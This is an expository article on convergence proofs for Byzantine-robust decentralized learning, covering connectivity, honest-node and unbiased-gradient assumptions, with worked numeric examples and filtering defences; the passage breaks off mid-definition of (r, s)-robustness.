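# Convergence of decentralized gradient methods under malicious nodes: connectivity, honest-node and unbiased-gradient assumptions

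## Peer-to-peer learning and the assumptions in its convergence proofs

Peer-to-peer learning, which most researchers call decentralized learning, trains one machine-learning model on many computers without a central server. Each computer, or node, keeps its own data and its own copy of the model. It improves its copy a little on its own data, exchanges copies with the nodes it is linked to, and averages the copies it receives with its own. Federated learning, which is better known, also leaves the data where they are, but a central server averages the updates. *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the server can become a bottleneck and that a crash or hack stops the whole system. Nodes also cannot always link directly to every other node. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy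 and Jaggi, 2022) gives the example of sensor networks, where a device can only reach others a short distance away.

Peer-to-peer learning has no central server, so no single party can check on all the others. Some nodes may be faulty, and an attacker may control others. A convergence proof shows that the training procedure, if it runs long enough, brings the honest nodes close to a good model whatever the malicious nodes do. These proofs usually assume that the honest nodes can still reach one another once the malicious ones are removed, that enough nodes or neighbours are honest, and that each node's noisy estimate of its gradient is right on average. The guarantee applies to a real network only if the proof's assumptions hold there.

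### The objective and the update rule

A model is a list of numbers, its parameters, which proofs treat as a vector x. Node i has a loss f_i(x), which measures how badly the model x fits that node's data. The shared objective is the average of the honest nodes' losses:

f(x) = (1/h) Σ f_i(x), summing over the h honest nodes.

The sum excludes malicious nodes' losses because a malicious node can manipulate its own loss at will, as *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (2023) explains. No honest node can compute f, because none knows which other nodes are honest. The definition is nonetheless standard, and both *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) and *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) use it.

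The gradient ∇f_i(x) points in the direction in which node i's loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss. Computing it on all of the node's data is slow, so the node estimates it from a small random batch. The estimate, g_i, is called a stochastic gradient, and it differs a little from ∇f_i(x) each time.

In every round a node replaces its model with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' models, and then takes a small step against its stochastic gradient. In symbols:

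x_i ← Σ_j W_ij x_j − η g_i

Here W_ij is the weight that node i gives to node j's model. It is zero unless i and j are linked or are the same node, and each node's weights add up to 1. The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) write the rule in this form in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*. The papers by Gaucher and colleagues and by He and colleagues reverse the order, so that each node takes its gradient step first and then sends out the result.

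The weights W_ij form the mixing matrix, and averaging without the gradient step is called gossip averaging. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026), which uses gossip averaging to combine rankings rather than to train models, states the basic fact that if the network is connected and every row and column of the mixing matrix sums to 1, repeated averaging brings every node to the average of all the starting values. The column condition keeps the network's mean fixed while the individual values change. Nodes can meet this condition without central planning. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) gives the Metropolis–Hastings rule as its concrete construction. Under this rule, two linked nodes give each other a weight of 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of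 their two neighbour counts, and each node gives its remaining weight to itself.

### A network of five nodes

Suppose five nodes, A to E, form two triangles, ABC and CDE, that share node C. Node C has four neighbours and each of the others has two. The Metropolis–Hastings rule then puts a weight of 1/5 on each link that touches C, and 1/3 on the links A–B and D–E.

Suppose that A is malicious. Deleting A and its links leaves the honest subgraph, which consists of the triangle C, D, E and node B, linked to C. This subgraph is connected because every honest node can still reach every other. The malicious weight at a node is the total weight it gives to malicious neighbours. Here it is 1/3 at B, 1/5 at C and zero at D and E. The maximum, 1/3, appears in most theorems. He and colleagues argue that malicious weight matters in a sparse network, rather than the share of malicious nodes, because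 a malicious node can send a different message along each of its links. One attacker with heavily weighted links to every other node can do more harm than many attackers at the edge of the network.

The spectral gap measures how fast the honest nodes would come to agree if they were left to themselves. To compute it, He and colleagues take the weight that each honest node gave to malicious neighbours and hand it back to the node's own model. Let each model be a single number, and let B hold 2, C hold 0, and D and E hold −1 each, so that the mean is 0. After one round of averaging B holds 1.6, C still holds 0, and D and E hold −0.8. All the distances from the mean have shrunk by a fifth. No other starting pattern shrinks more slowly, so the spectral gap γ is 1/5. In general γ is the number for which

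‖W̃x − x̄‖ ≤ (1 − γ) ‖x − x̄‖,

where W̃ is the honest nodes' mixing matrix, x lists their values and x̄ repeats their mean.

Algebraic connectivity is a closely related number that depends, in the simplest case, on the links alone. Write a matrix L, the Laplacian, with each node's count of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 wherever two nodes have a link. For B, C, D and E its eigenvalues (the factors by which the matrix stretches certain special vectors) are 0, 1, 3 and 4. The second-smallest, μ₂ = 1, is the algebraic connectivity, and it is zero exactly when a graph falls apart into separate pieces. If the nodes use I − L/4 as their mixing matrix, where I is the identity matrix and 4 is the largest eigenvalue μmax, the spectral gap is μ₂/μmax = 1/4 and no longer 1/5. So γ depends on the choice of weights as well as on the links. (Readers who compare papers should know that Gaucher and colleagues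 use the letter W for the Laplacian.)

Now suppose that A is honest and C is malicious. The maximum malicious weight falls from 1/3 to 1/5, since each of the four honest nodes gives C a weight of 1/5. But deleting C leaves two pairs, A–B and D–E, with no link between them, and both μ₂ and γ drop to zero. All the information A and B receive about the data at D and E comes through C, which can fabricate it. He et al. conclude that training on the combined data of all honest nodes is impossible in such a network, so a low malicious weight is not enough if the malicious node is the only link between groups of honest nodes.

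The term "fully connected" can mislead because papers define it differently. Guo and colleagues assume that the honest subgraph is "fully connected", which they define as having at least one path between every pair of honest nodes. He and colleagues use the term for a network in which every pair of nodes has a direct link, which gives γ = 1. When A is malicious, the honest subgraph above is fully connected by Guo's definition but far from it by He's.

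### What the malicious nodes can do

Papers in this field call malicious nodes Byzantine, after the Byzantine generals problem, a puzzle in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Under the usual threat model, malicious nodes know the algorithm and every honest node's data and model, collude with each other, and may send any message. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) explicitly allows them to send different updates to different honest nodes within the same round. In the formulation of He and colleagues, they cannot alter an honest node's state or tamper with messages between two linked honest nodes.

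Other, less obvious assumptions also limit the attacker. Dezhboro and colleagues describe theirs as "omniscient but not prescient": it may see the random batches that honest nodes have already drawn, but not the ones they will draw next. If it could see those too, it could time its messages so that the honest nodes' noise no longer averaged out. Sinha and colleagues rule out forged and fake identities. He and colleagues treat the Sybil attack, in which one attacker invents any number of fake nodes, as a separate problem. The usual model also excludes attacks on the links between nodes. *RESIST* (Fang, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who changes messages in transit, possibly on different links in each round, and shows that the usual node-level attack is the special case in which the affected links never change.

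Papers also differ on what honest nodes know about their neighbours. Zhang and colleagues assume that an honest node does not know how many of its neighbours are malicious, while the method of Guo and colleagues requires each node to know what share of its neighbours is honest.

Guo and colleagues prove that, under the plain update rule, a single malicious node can shift the model of any honest node it can reach by any amount. Suppose every node in the five-node network gives equal weight to itself and each neighbour. To move D's model by a vector v, A adds 15v to the model it sends to C. C averages five models, so its own model moves by 3v. D averages three, so its model moves by v one round later. Theorems about malicious nodes therefore concern modified versions of the update rule that replace the plain average with a robust aggregation rule. In ClippedGossip, the rule that He and colleagues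 propose, a node shortens the difference between a neighbour's model and its own if that difference exceeds a set length.

### The usual assumptions

Six assumptions recur, in one form or another, across most of the proofs.

| Assumption | Formula | Its job |
|---|---|---|
| Connected honest subgraph | μ₂ > 0, or equivalently γ > 0 | It makes averaging pull all the honest models together. |
| Few malicious nodes, or little malicious weight | At most b malicious nodes; or, at every honest node i, Σ W_ij over malicious j ≤ δmax | It limits how far malicious messages can drag an honest model once a robust rule is in place. |
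| Unbiased gradients | E[g_i(x)] = ∇f_i(x) | It lets the noise cancel out over many steps. |
| Bounded gradient variance | E‖g_i(x) − ∇f_i(x)‖² ≤ σ² | It limits the noise in any one step. |
| Bounded data heterogeneity | (1/h) Σ ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ², over honest i | It limits how far the honest nodes' own data pull them apart. |
| Smoothness | ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_i(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ | It stops the gradient from changing abruptly, so that a small enough step lowers the loss. |

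(E stands for the expected value over the random batch, and the L in the last row is a constant, not the Laplacian.)

The third row concerns ∇f_i, the gradient of the node's own loss, rather than ∇f, the gradient of the shared objective. A hospital that treats only children can compute an unbiased gradient for its own patients that points in the wrong direction for other hospitals' patients. The heterogeneity bound limits the difference between ∇f_i and ∇f. Guo and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues, remove this difference by assuming that all honest nodes draw their data from one distribution. Unbiasedness can also follow from a paper's definitions without being stated as a separate assumption. He and colleagues define f_i as the expected loss over node i's data and draw the batches from those same data, which makes the stochastic gradient unbiased by construction.

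Connectivity is sometimes part of the problem statement too. Zhang and colleagues give every honest node its own model and require linked honest nodes to agree. This requirement guarantees a single common model only if the honest subgraph is connected, so they assume connectivity for the problem to make sense.

Recent papers still make these assumptions. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (August 2026) makes nearly all of them: smoothness, unbiased gradients with bounded variance, a mixing matrix whose rows and columns each sum to 1, a fixed minimum rate of agreement in every round, and bounded heterogeneity. Its main theorem also assumes that screening has already removed every malicious node. If some malicious weight remains, the paper requires that weight to be small relative to the connectivity of the honest graph and the malicious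 messages to be bounded in size. Dezhboro and colleagues (April 2026) assume smoothness and unbiased gradients with bounded variance. Zhang and colleagues (April 2026) assume a connected honest subgraph, unbiased local gradients, and fewer than half of all nodes malicious. Sinha and colleagues (November 2026) still fix a maximum number b of malicious nodes. They arrange the nodes in a ring, and each node receives models from the 2b nodes before it, so at least b of those models are honest wherever the malicious nodes are.

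Researchers have been most willing to revise the heterogeneity assumption, at least for learning with a server. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) calls the bound in the table too restrictive, because it fails even for simple least-squares regression, and adopts a weaker one that lets the spread between nodes grow with the size of the shared gradient. Some bound still seems necessary, since *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) notes that no method can be robust if honest nodes may differ without limit. Intuitively, an honest node with very unusual data sends updates that look like an attack.

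### Three things a theorem can establish

Theorems with similar assumptions can have quite different conclusions. Some establish only that the honest nodes agree, meaning that the consensus error, the average squared distance between their models and the mean of those models, becomes small. *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds* (2026) proves a version of this in which the honest nodes end up near agreement but not necessarily in exact agreement. Agreement is of little use by itself, because nodes that ignored their data and set every parameter to zero would agree perfectly.

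A stronger kind of theorem shows that the honest nodes' models are good for the shared objective. For neural networks, "good" means only that the gradient ∇f is close to zero, so the model is near a stationary point, which may not be even locally best. Dezhboro and colleagues prove that the models end up near the unique best one, but only because they also assume that the shared objective is strongly convex, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point. Gaucher and colleagues prove both that the honest nodes' models come to agree and that they are good in the gradient sense. After T rounds, their consensus error is of order 1/T. Their bound on the squared gradient has one part that shrinks like 1/√T and another, the error floor, that is proportional to ζ² and remains however long training runs.

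Neither result shows whether a node does better by joining the network than by training alone. A node that trains alone is immune to every attack described above, and He and colleagues complained that earlier methods came with no evidence of doing better than that. Fang and colleagues do offer such a guarantee, provided that all nodes sample from the same population. As data accumulate, their method's error falls at a rate between that of a node on its own and that of the whole network with no attacker. *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning* (2026) offers a weaker safeguard. When the neighbours' predictions are poor, a gate reduces their influence and the node falls back towards training on its own data, so that collaboration does not badly harm it.

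A proof that the nodes reach a good common model may not show that this model is better than one a node could train alone. If a node's data are no more unusual than the average node's, training alone until its own gradient vanishes leaves the squared norm of the shared objective's gradient at no more than about ζ². He and colleagues prove an error floor proportional to δmax ζ²/γ², which, leaving constants aside, improves on ζ² only if δmax is smaller than γ². The five-node network with A malicious does not meet this condition, since δmax is 1/3 and γ² is 1/25.

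## The convergence proof when every node is honest

If no node is malicious, the plain update rule, called decentralized stochastic gradient descent (decentralized SGD), works. Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues (2020) give a standard proof of its convergence in *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates*. The proof tracks, from round to round, how good the nodes' mean model is and how far the individual models are from that mean.

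In a small example, four nodes are connected in a line, 1–2–3–4, and each model is a single number x. Node i has the loss ½(x − a_i)², which is lowest at a_i, and the four values of a_i are 0, 0, 10 and 10. If they trained alone, nodes 1 and 2 would converge to 0 and nodes 3 and 4 to 10. The shared objective is lowest at 5. The Metropolis–Hastings rule gives every link a weight of 1/3, so the end nodes give their own models a weight of 2/3 and the middle nodes give theirs 1/3.

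The mixing matrix has eigenvalues 1, 0.805, 0.333 and −0.138. The eigenvalue 1 corresponds to agreement among all nodes. The slowest-shrinking pattern of disagreement is multiplied by the next largest eigenvalue, 0.805, each round, so the spectral gap γ is about 0.195. Node i's gradient, x − a_i, differs from the shared gradient, x − 5, by 5 at every node and every x, so the data heterogeneity ζ² is 25.

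### The mean model takes a noisy gradient step

Let x̄ be the mean of the n models. Averaging the update rule over all nodes gives

x̄ ← x̄ − η (1/n) Σ g_i.

The mixing weights cancel because each column of the mixing matrix sums to 1. In the example, suppose that every node starts at 0, uses exact gradients and takes steps of size 0.1. The mean goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.95, covering a tenth of the remaining distance to 5 in each round. But node 1 stays at 0 until the third round, because information about node 3's data travels only one link per round.

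Now split the average stochastic gradient into m, the average of the true gradients ∇f_i(x_i), and e, the average of the nodes' errors g_i − ∇f_i(x_i). Smoothness limits how much the shared objective can curve during one step:

f(x̄ − η(m + e)) ≤ f(x̄) − η⟨∇f(x̄), m + e⟩ + (Lη²/2) ‖m + e‖²,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. Multiplying this out gives two terms in which the noise e meets a gradient, namely −η⟨∇f(x̄), e⟩ and Lη²⟨m, e⟩. Both have an expected value of zero if each node's stochastic gradient is unbiased for that node's own loss. The proof needs unbiasedness here because −η⟨∇f(x̄), e⟩ is of order η, just like the progress that the step makes, so a smaller step size would not make it relatively less important. If every gradient in the example had a constant error b, the mean would settle at 5 − b for any step size.

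Random sampling from a node's own data normally justifies the unbiased-gradient assumption. For a batch of B samples out of M, the variance of the resulting gradient is (M − B)/(B(M − 1)) times that of a single-sample gradient (Chen, Michelusi and colleagues, 2026, *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints*). A batch of 10 out of 1,000 therefore cuts the variance to about a tenth.

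The only noise left in the inequality is (Lη²/2) E‖e‖². If the nodes' errors are independent, the products of different nodes' errors vanish on average, and

E‖e‖² = (1/n²) Σ E‖g_i − ∇f_i(x_i)‖² ≤ σ²/n.

This line uses the variance bound. It also assumes independence between nodes, which authors often leave implicit in how they define the sampling. If all nodes shared the same error in each round, the noise would stay at σ² however many nodes took part. The variance bound is stronger than necessary. Koloskova and colleagues bound the noise only at the optimum when the losses are convex, and otherwise let it grow with the size of the gradients.

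One gap remains. The nodes compute their gradients at their own models and not at x̄, so m is not quite ∇f(x̄). Smoothness comes in again here, since it implies that ‖m − ∇f(x̄)‖² ≤ L²C, where C is the consensus error. A little algebra then gives, for any step size up to 1/L,

E f(x̄ after the step) ≤ f(x̄) − (η/2) ‖∇f(x̄)‖² + (ηL²/2) C + Lη²σ²/(2n).

Koloskova and colleagues prove the same kind of inequality, with slightly larger constants, under their weaker noise assumption. The second term on the right is the progress ordinary gradient descent would make, the third is the error from disagreement among the nodes, and the fourth is the error from noise. So far the proof has not used connectivity or the heterogeneity bound.

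### Averaging pulls the models together and gradients push them apart

The proof needs both assumptions to keep C small. In each round, averaging multiplies the models' distance from their mean by at most 1 − γ. The gradient steps then push the models apart again because the nodes have different data.

To combine the two effects, the proof uses the inequality ‖a + b‖² ≤ (1 + γ)‖a‖² + (1 + 1/γ)‖b‖². Here a is the disagreement left after averaging, and b is the new disagreement that the true gradients create. The first part becomes at most (1 − γ)C, since (1 + γ)(1 − γ)² is less than 1 − γ. For the second part, smoothness and the heterogeneity bound together limit the average squared spread of the gradients to 2L²C + 2ζ². The noise adds at most η²σ², again because unbiasedness removes the cross term. If the step size is at most γ/(3L), the result is

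E C after the step ≤ (1 − γ/2) C + η² (4ζ²/γ + σ²).

If all nodes start from the same model, the expected consensus error can therefore never exceed

η² (8ζ²/γ² + 2σ²/γ).

Heterogeneity does more harm than noise in a badly connected network, because its term has γ² in the denominator. A node's data move its model in much the same direction every round, and the moves from about 1/γ rounds accumulate before averaging cancels them. They add up to a distance of about ηζ/γ, and squaring that distance gives the γ². Noise changes direction each round, so much of it cancels.

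### The rate

The last step adds up the inequality for f over T rounds and inserts the bound on C. Let F be the difference between the shared objective at the starting model and its lowest value. Dividing by ηT/2 gives

average of E‖∇f(x̄)‖² over the T rounds ≤ 2F/(ηT) + Lησ²/n + L²η² (8ζ²/γ² + 2σ²/γ).

A larger step size shrinks the first term but increases the other two. For long runs, the best compromise is a step size proportional to √(n/T), which makes the first two terms of order σ/√(nT) and, for a given network, the third only of order 1/T.

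Koloskova and colleagues express the result as the number of rounds needed to bring the average squared gradient below a target ε. For a fixed network, and leaving out constant factors, it is

LF × [ σ²/(nε²) + (ζ + σ√p)/(p ε^(3/2)) + 1/(pε) ].

Their p serves the same purpose as the spectral gap γ but measures how much squared distances shrink, so p = 1 − (1 − γ)². In the four-node example, p is about 0.352.

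As ε becomes small, the first term dominates, and it contains neither p nor ζ. Doubling the number of nodes then halves the number of rounds needed, which is called linear speedup. A poorly connected network or very different data across nodes delays this speedup but does not prevent it, though the delay can be long. On a ring of 100 nodes with weights of 1/3, p is about 0.0026, so the 1/p in the other terms is about 380. On such rings, 1/p grows with the square of the number of nodes.

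A better proof could not remove the dependence on heterogeneity. Koloskova and colleagues construct strongly convex losses for which, even without noise, the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to ζ/√ε, unless averaging brings all nodes to agreement in a single round. They also checked their rates on least-squares problems with 25 nodes, connected in a ring, in a torus (a grid whose opposite edges join), or with every node linked to every other. When the gradients were very noisy, neither the network nor the heterogeneity affected the number of rounds. Without noise, increasing ζ² tenfold multiplied the number of rounds by roughly √10, as the theory predicts.

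Later work has improved the slower terms. He and colleagues show that if each node also averages its own recent gradients (momentum), the term σ/(√γ ε^(3/2)) becomes σ^(2/3)/(γ^(2/3) ε^(4/3)), which is smaller when ε is small. *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD* (2026) replaces the spectral gap in part of the rate with all the eigenvalues of the mixing matrix. This helps explain why the network matters less than older theorems imply when nodes have similar data, but the heterogeneity terms still depend on the gap. For convex losses, *Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization over Networks* (2026) proves a better rate for a more elaborate, accelerated method, and this rate depends only logarithmically on heterogeneity.

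### What a constant step size leaves behind

The rate above uses a step size that shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows. If the step size stays fixed, as it may in practice, the nodes in the example never all reach 5, even with exact gradients and unlimited rounds. Setting each node's model after a round equal to its model before it gives four linear equations with these solutions:

| Step size | Where nodes 1 to 4 settle | Consensus error | Rounds for the mean to cover 99% of the way from 0 to 5 |
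|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.04, 3.95, 6.05, 6.96 | 2.47 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 4.71, 4.86, 5.14, 5.29 | 0.051 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 4.97, 4.99, 5.01, 5.03 | 0.00056 | 4,603 |

At a step size of 0.1, node 1 stops at 3.04 because its averaging and gradient steps cancel there. Averaging with node 2 moves it up by (3.95 − 3.04)/3, or about 0.30, and its own gradient step moves it back down by 0.1 × 3.04, which is also about 0.30. A smaller step size shrinks the gradient step but not the averaging step, so the nodes settle closer together but take proportionally longer to get there. For a small step size η, the end nodes miss the optimum by about 30η and the middle nodes by about 15η.

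The mean of the four models is exactly 5 in every row, but only because the four losses have the same curvature. In general, a constant step size guarantees only that the mean stops moving when the gradients, each taken at its own node's model, average to zero. If the curvatures differ, the mean can also differ from the minimizer.

This limitation has been known for a long time. For strongly convex losses, Yuan, Ling and Yin (2013), in *On the Convergence of Decentralized Gradient Descent*, proved that the nodes approach the optimum quickly but only to within a distance proportional to the step size. *On Nonconvex Decentralized Gradient Descent* (2016) explains that a fixed step size finds a stationary point of a modified function and not of the original objective. In the example, the nodes are really minimising

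Σ ½(x_i − a_i)² + (1/(6η)) Σ (x_i − x_j)²,

where the second sum runs over the links. One can picture springs that tie each node to its neighbours as well as to its own data. The springs between neighbours become stiffer as η shrinks, but they are never rigid.

Chen and colleagues give a general bound for strongly convex losses. With noisy gradients and a small constant step size, the average squared distance from the optimum ends up no larger than

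2ησ²/μ + 2η²κ²Δ/(1 − λ₂)².

Here μ is the smallest curvature of the losses, κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, Δ is the heterogeneity at the optimum, and λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the mixing matrix. In the example with no noise and η = 0.01, the bound is 0.13 and the true value is 0.051, so the bound has the right order of magnitude. Its noise term is looser because it does not shrink as the number of nodes grows.

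Versini, Mangold and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Tight Analysis of Decentralized SGD*, replace such bounds with formulas that are exact to first order in the step size. They treat training as a Markov chain, since each round's models depend only on the previous round's models and fresh noise. For strongly convex losses and a small enough constant step size, the chain converges to a stationary distribution that does not depend on the starting point. The models keep fluctuating, but the pattern of their fluctuations stops changing. The bias is the distance between the centre of that distribution and the optimum.

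The first part of the bias comes from heterogeneity and the network together. It is proportional to the step size, and it disappears if all local losses have the same minimum or if every node averages equally with all others. The last condition depends on whether nodes average before or after the gradient step. Versini and colleagues let nodes average after it, which brings the models closer together at the end of the round. In the example with a step size of 0.1, their order gives 3.23, 4.30, 5.70 and 6.77. The second part of the bias comes from noise. It is zero for quadratic losses like those in the example. For other losses it is proportional to η/n and, to first order, does not depend on the network.

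Their more surprising result is that, to first order, the variance of every node's own model is proportional to η/n for any connected network, so each node gets nearly the full benefit of the others' data without a final averaging step. In the four-node example, if independent noise of equal variance is added to the four gradients, the variance of a node's model at η = 0.01 is on average 3.6 times lower than that of a node training alone, close to the ideal factor of 4. At η = 0.1 the factor is only 2.2, because the higher-order terms, which depend on the network, are no longer small. For the same reason, adding nodes to a ring eventually stopped helping in simulations by Versini and colleagues.

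There are several ways to remove the bias. Chen and colleagues report that step sizes shrinking like 1/t lead to the exact optimum for strongly convex losses, with a squared error of order 1/t² for exact gradients and 1/t for noisy ones. Gradient tracking keeps the step size constant. Each node maintains a second vector y_i, an estimate of the average gradient across the network, and steps against y_i in place of its own gradient:

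y_i ← Σ_j W_ij y_j + ∇f_i(new x_i) − ∇f_i(old x_i).

If each y_i starts as node i's own gradient, the mean of the y_i always equals the mean of the nodes' current gradients. When all four nodes in the example hold 5 and every y_i is zero, they no longer move apart. However, each node must send two vectors per round instead of one.

Versini and colleagues propose a less demanding method, Richardson–Romberg extrapolation. The nodes train twice, once with step size η and once with η/2, and each node then doubles its second result and subtracts its first. The main part of the bias cancels because it is proportional to the step size. In the example, combining the results for step sizes 0.01 and 0.005 gives 4.993, 4.997, 5.003 and 5.007, so the worst error falls from 0.285 to 0.007.

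### Cutting a link

Suppose the link between nodes 2 and 3 fails, and each of them moves the weight it gave the other's model to its own. Nodes 1 and 2 are now disconnected from nodes 3 and 4, so the first pair settles at 0 and the second at 10. This happens at every step size small enough for the updates to settle, so shrinking the step size no longer helps.

The eigenvalue 1 now appears twice and γ is zero, which makes the bound on the consensus error infinite. The first half of the proof still holds, and the mean of the four models is still 5. A theorem that covers only the mean model could therefore guarantee convergence to the optimum while every node's model is off by 5. The mean equals the shared optimum only because the losses have equal curvature. If the losses of nodes 3 and 4 had three times the curvature, the shared optimum would be 7.5, but the nodes would still settle at 0 and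 10, with a mean of 5.

Ye and Ling (2024), in *Generalization Error Matters in Decentralized Learning Under Byzantine Attacks*, call what honest nodes learn in separate parts of a network "isolated" models. As the example shows, this happens without any attacker. (Impossibility results with attackers go further, because malicious nodes can also do serious damage when the honest nodes are connected but only weakly.)

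Heterogeneity makes the cut harmful. If all four nodes had a_i = 5, each would find 5 with or without the link, and the cut would only prevent them from averaging out more noise. This holds for convex losses. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD* notes that different nodes can converge to different stationary points, and that the average of their models may not be a stationary point.

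Connectivity is not quite sufficient either. Chen and colleagues give the example of two linked nodes that each adopt the other's model completely. They swap models forever without agreeing, and the mixing matrix has the eigenvalue −1, which makes γ zero. *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (Colin, Bellet and colleagues, 2026) excludes such cases by requiring that the network is not bipartite, meaning that it cannot be split into two groups with links only between the groups. Another remedy is for every node to keep some weight on its own model. The Metropolis–Hastings rule always ensures this, which is why the four-node line converges even though it is bipartite.

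### Networks that change over time

Because real links come and go, the proof usually assumes only that, for some number B, the links that work during any B consecutive rounds together connect the network. *Anderson Acceleration for Distributed Constrained Optimization over Time-varying Networks* (2026) calls this B-connectivity and notes that the network may be disconnected at any given moment.

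In the four-node example, let links 1–2 and 3–4 work in odd rounds and link 2–3 in even rounds. The network is not connected in any single round, but averaging still shrinks the disagreement by at least 23% over each pair of rounds, compared with 35% if all three links always worked. Information from node 1 still reaches node 4 because it can cross each link in the next round when that link works.

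Koloskova and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that over every τ rounds the squared disagreement shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − p. Randomly chosen links can satisfy this even if they are not certain to connect all the nodes within any fixed period. Suppose that in each round one of the three links in the example is picked at random, and the two nodes at its ends replace their models with the average of the two. The squared disagreement then falls by at least about 10% per round on average. Even a long run of rounds in which nothing happens does no lasting damage. Slower mixing does slow convergence. The rate depends on p and τ only through p/τ, so a network that takes ten times as long to achieve the same mixing behaves like one with a tenth of the gap. The assumption also covers nodes that take several gradient steps between exchanges to save communication.

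### One-way links

One-way links also make it harder to ensure that the columns of the mixing matrix sum to 1, as the rows do. A node sets its own row, but its column holds the weights that other nodes give it. With two-way links, neighbours can use a common weight for each other, which makes the columns sum to 1 as well. With one-way links, a node may not have a list of the nodes that receive its messages.

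Suppose that in the example node 2 lowers the weight it gives node 1 from 1/3 to 1/6 and adds the difference to its own weight, while nothing else changes. Every node can still reach every other, but node 1 now has half as much long-run influence as each of the others. As the step size shrinks, the nodes therefore agree on 40/7, about 5.71, instead of 5. If node 2 ignores node 1, the data at node 1 have no effect on the result and the nodes agree on 6.67. In both cases the nodes reach agreement on the optimum of the wrong objective, so the first line of the proof fails. *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning* (2026) observes that spectral analyses of decentralized learning have mainly assumed communication that gives all nodes equal long-run influence.

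Connectivity also needs a stricter definition. A directed network is strongly connected if a directed path leads from every node to every other. The network in which node 2 ignores node 1 is not strongly connected, because no path leads out of node 1. For directed networks that change over time, *Decentralized Optimization over Time-Varying Row-Stochastic Digraphs* (2025) requires only that the links within each time window together form a strongly connected network. It proves that after enough windows, every node's information has reached every other node with at least some fixed minimum weight. The closest earlier result also required each lasting link to reappear within every window.

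Strong connectivity guarantees that every node's information reaches all the others, but not with equal weight, so algorithms for directed networks need a correction. A common one is push-sum, which Chen and colleagues describe. Each node splits its value among itself and its receivers in shares that add up to 1, which keeps the network's total constant. Each node also holds a second number, which starts at 1 and which it splits in the same shares. If a node receives too much, both of its numbers end up too large by the same factor, so dividing the first by the second gives the true average.

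## Proofs about how many honest neighbours a node needs

A single malicious node breaks the plain update rule, and distance protects nobody. In the five-node network, A had to add 15v to its message to shift D's model by v. The theorem of Guo and colleagues gives the factor for any path, if nodes give equal weight to themselves and to each neighbour. When the target is τ links away and the nodes on the path to it have d_1, …, d_τ neighbours, the attacker adds

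v × (d_1 + 1)(d_2 + 1) ⋯ (d_τ + 1)

to the model it sends out, and the shift arrives τ rounds later. The proof is an induction along the path.

On a ring, every node has two neighbours, so each link multiplies the factor by 3. The factor is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, for a target ten links away, so a node that rejected absurdly large models would stop this attack.

A malicious node can also succeed without sending large values. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, prove that if a malicious node never changes its model, the step size shrinks to zero, and the attacker has a path to every honest node, then all honest nodes converge to the attacker's model. In the earlier four-node line, suppose node 4 is malicious and fixed at 100. The honest nodes' shared optimum is then 10/3. At a step size of 0.01 they settle at 84.7, 87.2 and 92.4, and at 0.001 they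 settle at 98.3, 98.6 and 99.1. Reducing the step size makes honest nodes more accurate when there is no attacker, but here it moves them closer to the attacker's model.

### Discarding extreme values

The oldest defence is to discard extreme values before averaging. Let b (usually written F or f in papers on this defence) be the largest number of malicious nodes the network has to tolerate. In Sundaram and Gharesifard's version, which they call local filtering, each node discards the b largest received values above its own and the b smallest below it. If a side has fewer than b values, the node discards them all. It then averages the remaining values with its own and takes a gradient step. The trimmed mean is almost the same, except that a node discards the b largest and b smallest received values regardless of its own value.

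Suppose b is 1 and a node that holds 5 receives 2, 4, 7 and 1,000. It discards 2 and 1,000 and averages 4, 5 and 7 to get 5.33. If the attacker sends 6.9 instead of 1,000, the node discards 2 and 7 and averages 4, 5 and 6.9 to get 5.3. The node now keeps the malicious value, but that value lies between two honest values, 5 and 7. The same is true of any malicious value the node keeps. If the value is above the node's own, the node has discarded b larger values, and at most b − 1 of those can be malicious, so at least one is honest.

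Averaging therefore keeps every honest node within the range of the honest values. Sundaram and Gharesifard also show that the filtered average always equals a weighted average of honest values alone, so the attacker can only influence the weights. In the example, 6.9 is 95% of 7 plus 5% of 5.

However, the filter can make a node discard up to 2b values in every round, and all of them may come from honest neighbours. The graph must therefore stay connected without the links that carried those values, as well as without the malicious nodes.

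### Which networks still reach agreement

Sundaram and Gharesifard measure this kind of connectivity with (r, s)-robustness. Take any two groups of nodes that do not overlap, and for each node in them count the neighbours outside its own group. A network is (r, s)-robust if at least one of these statements is true for every such pair of groups:

- every node in one group has at least r neighbours outside it;
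- every node in the other group has at least r neighbours outside it;
- at least s nodes in the two groups together have at least r neighbours outside their own group.

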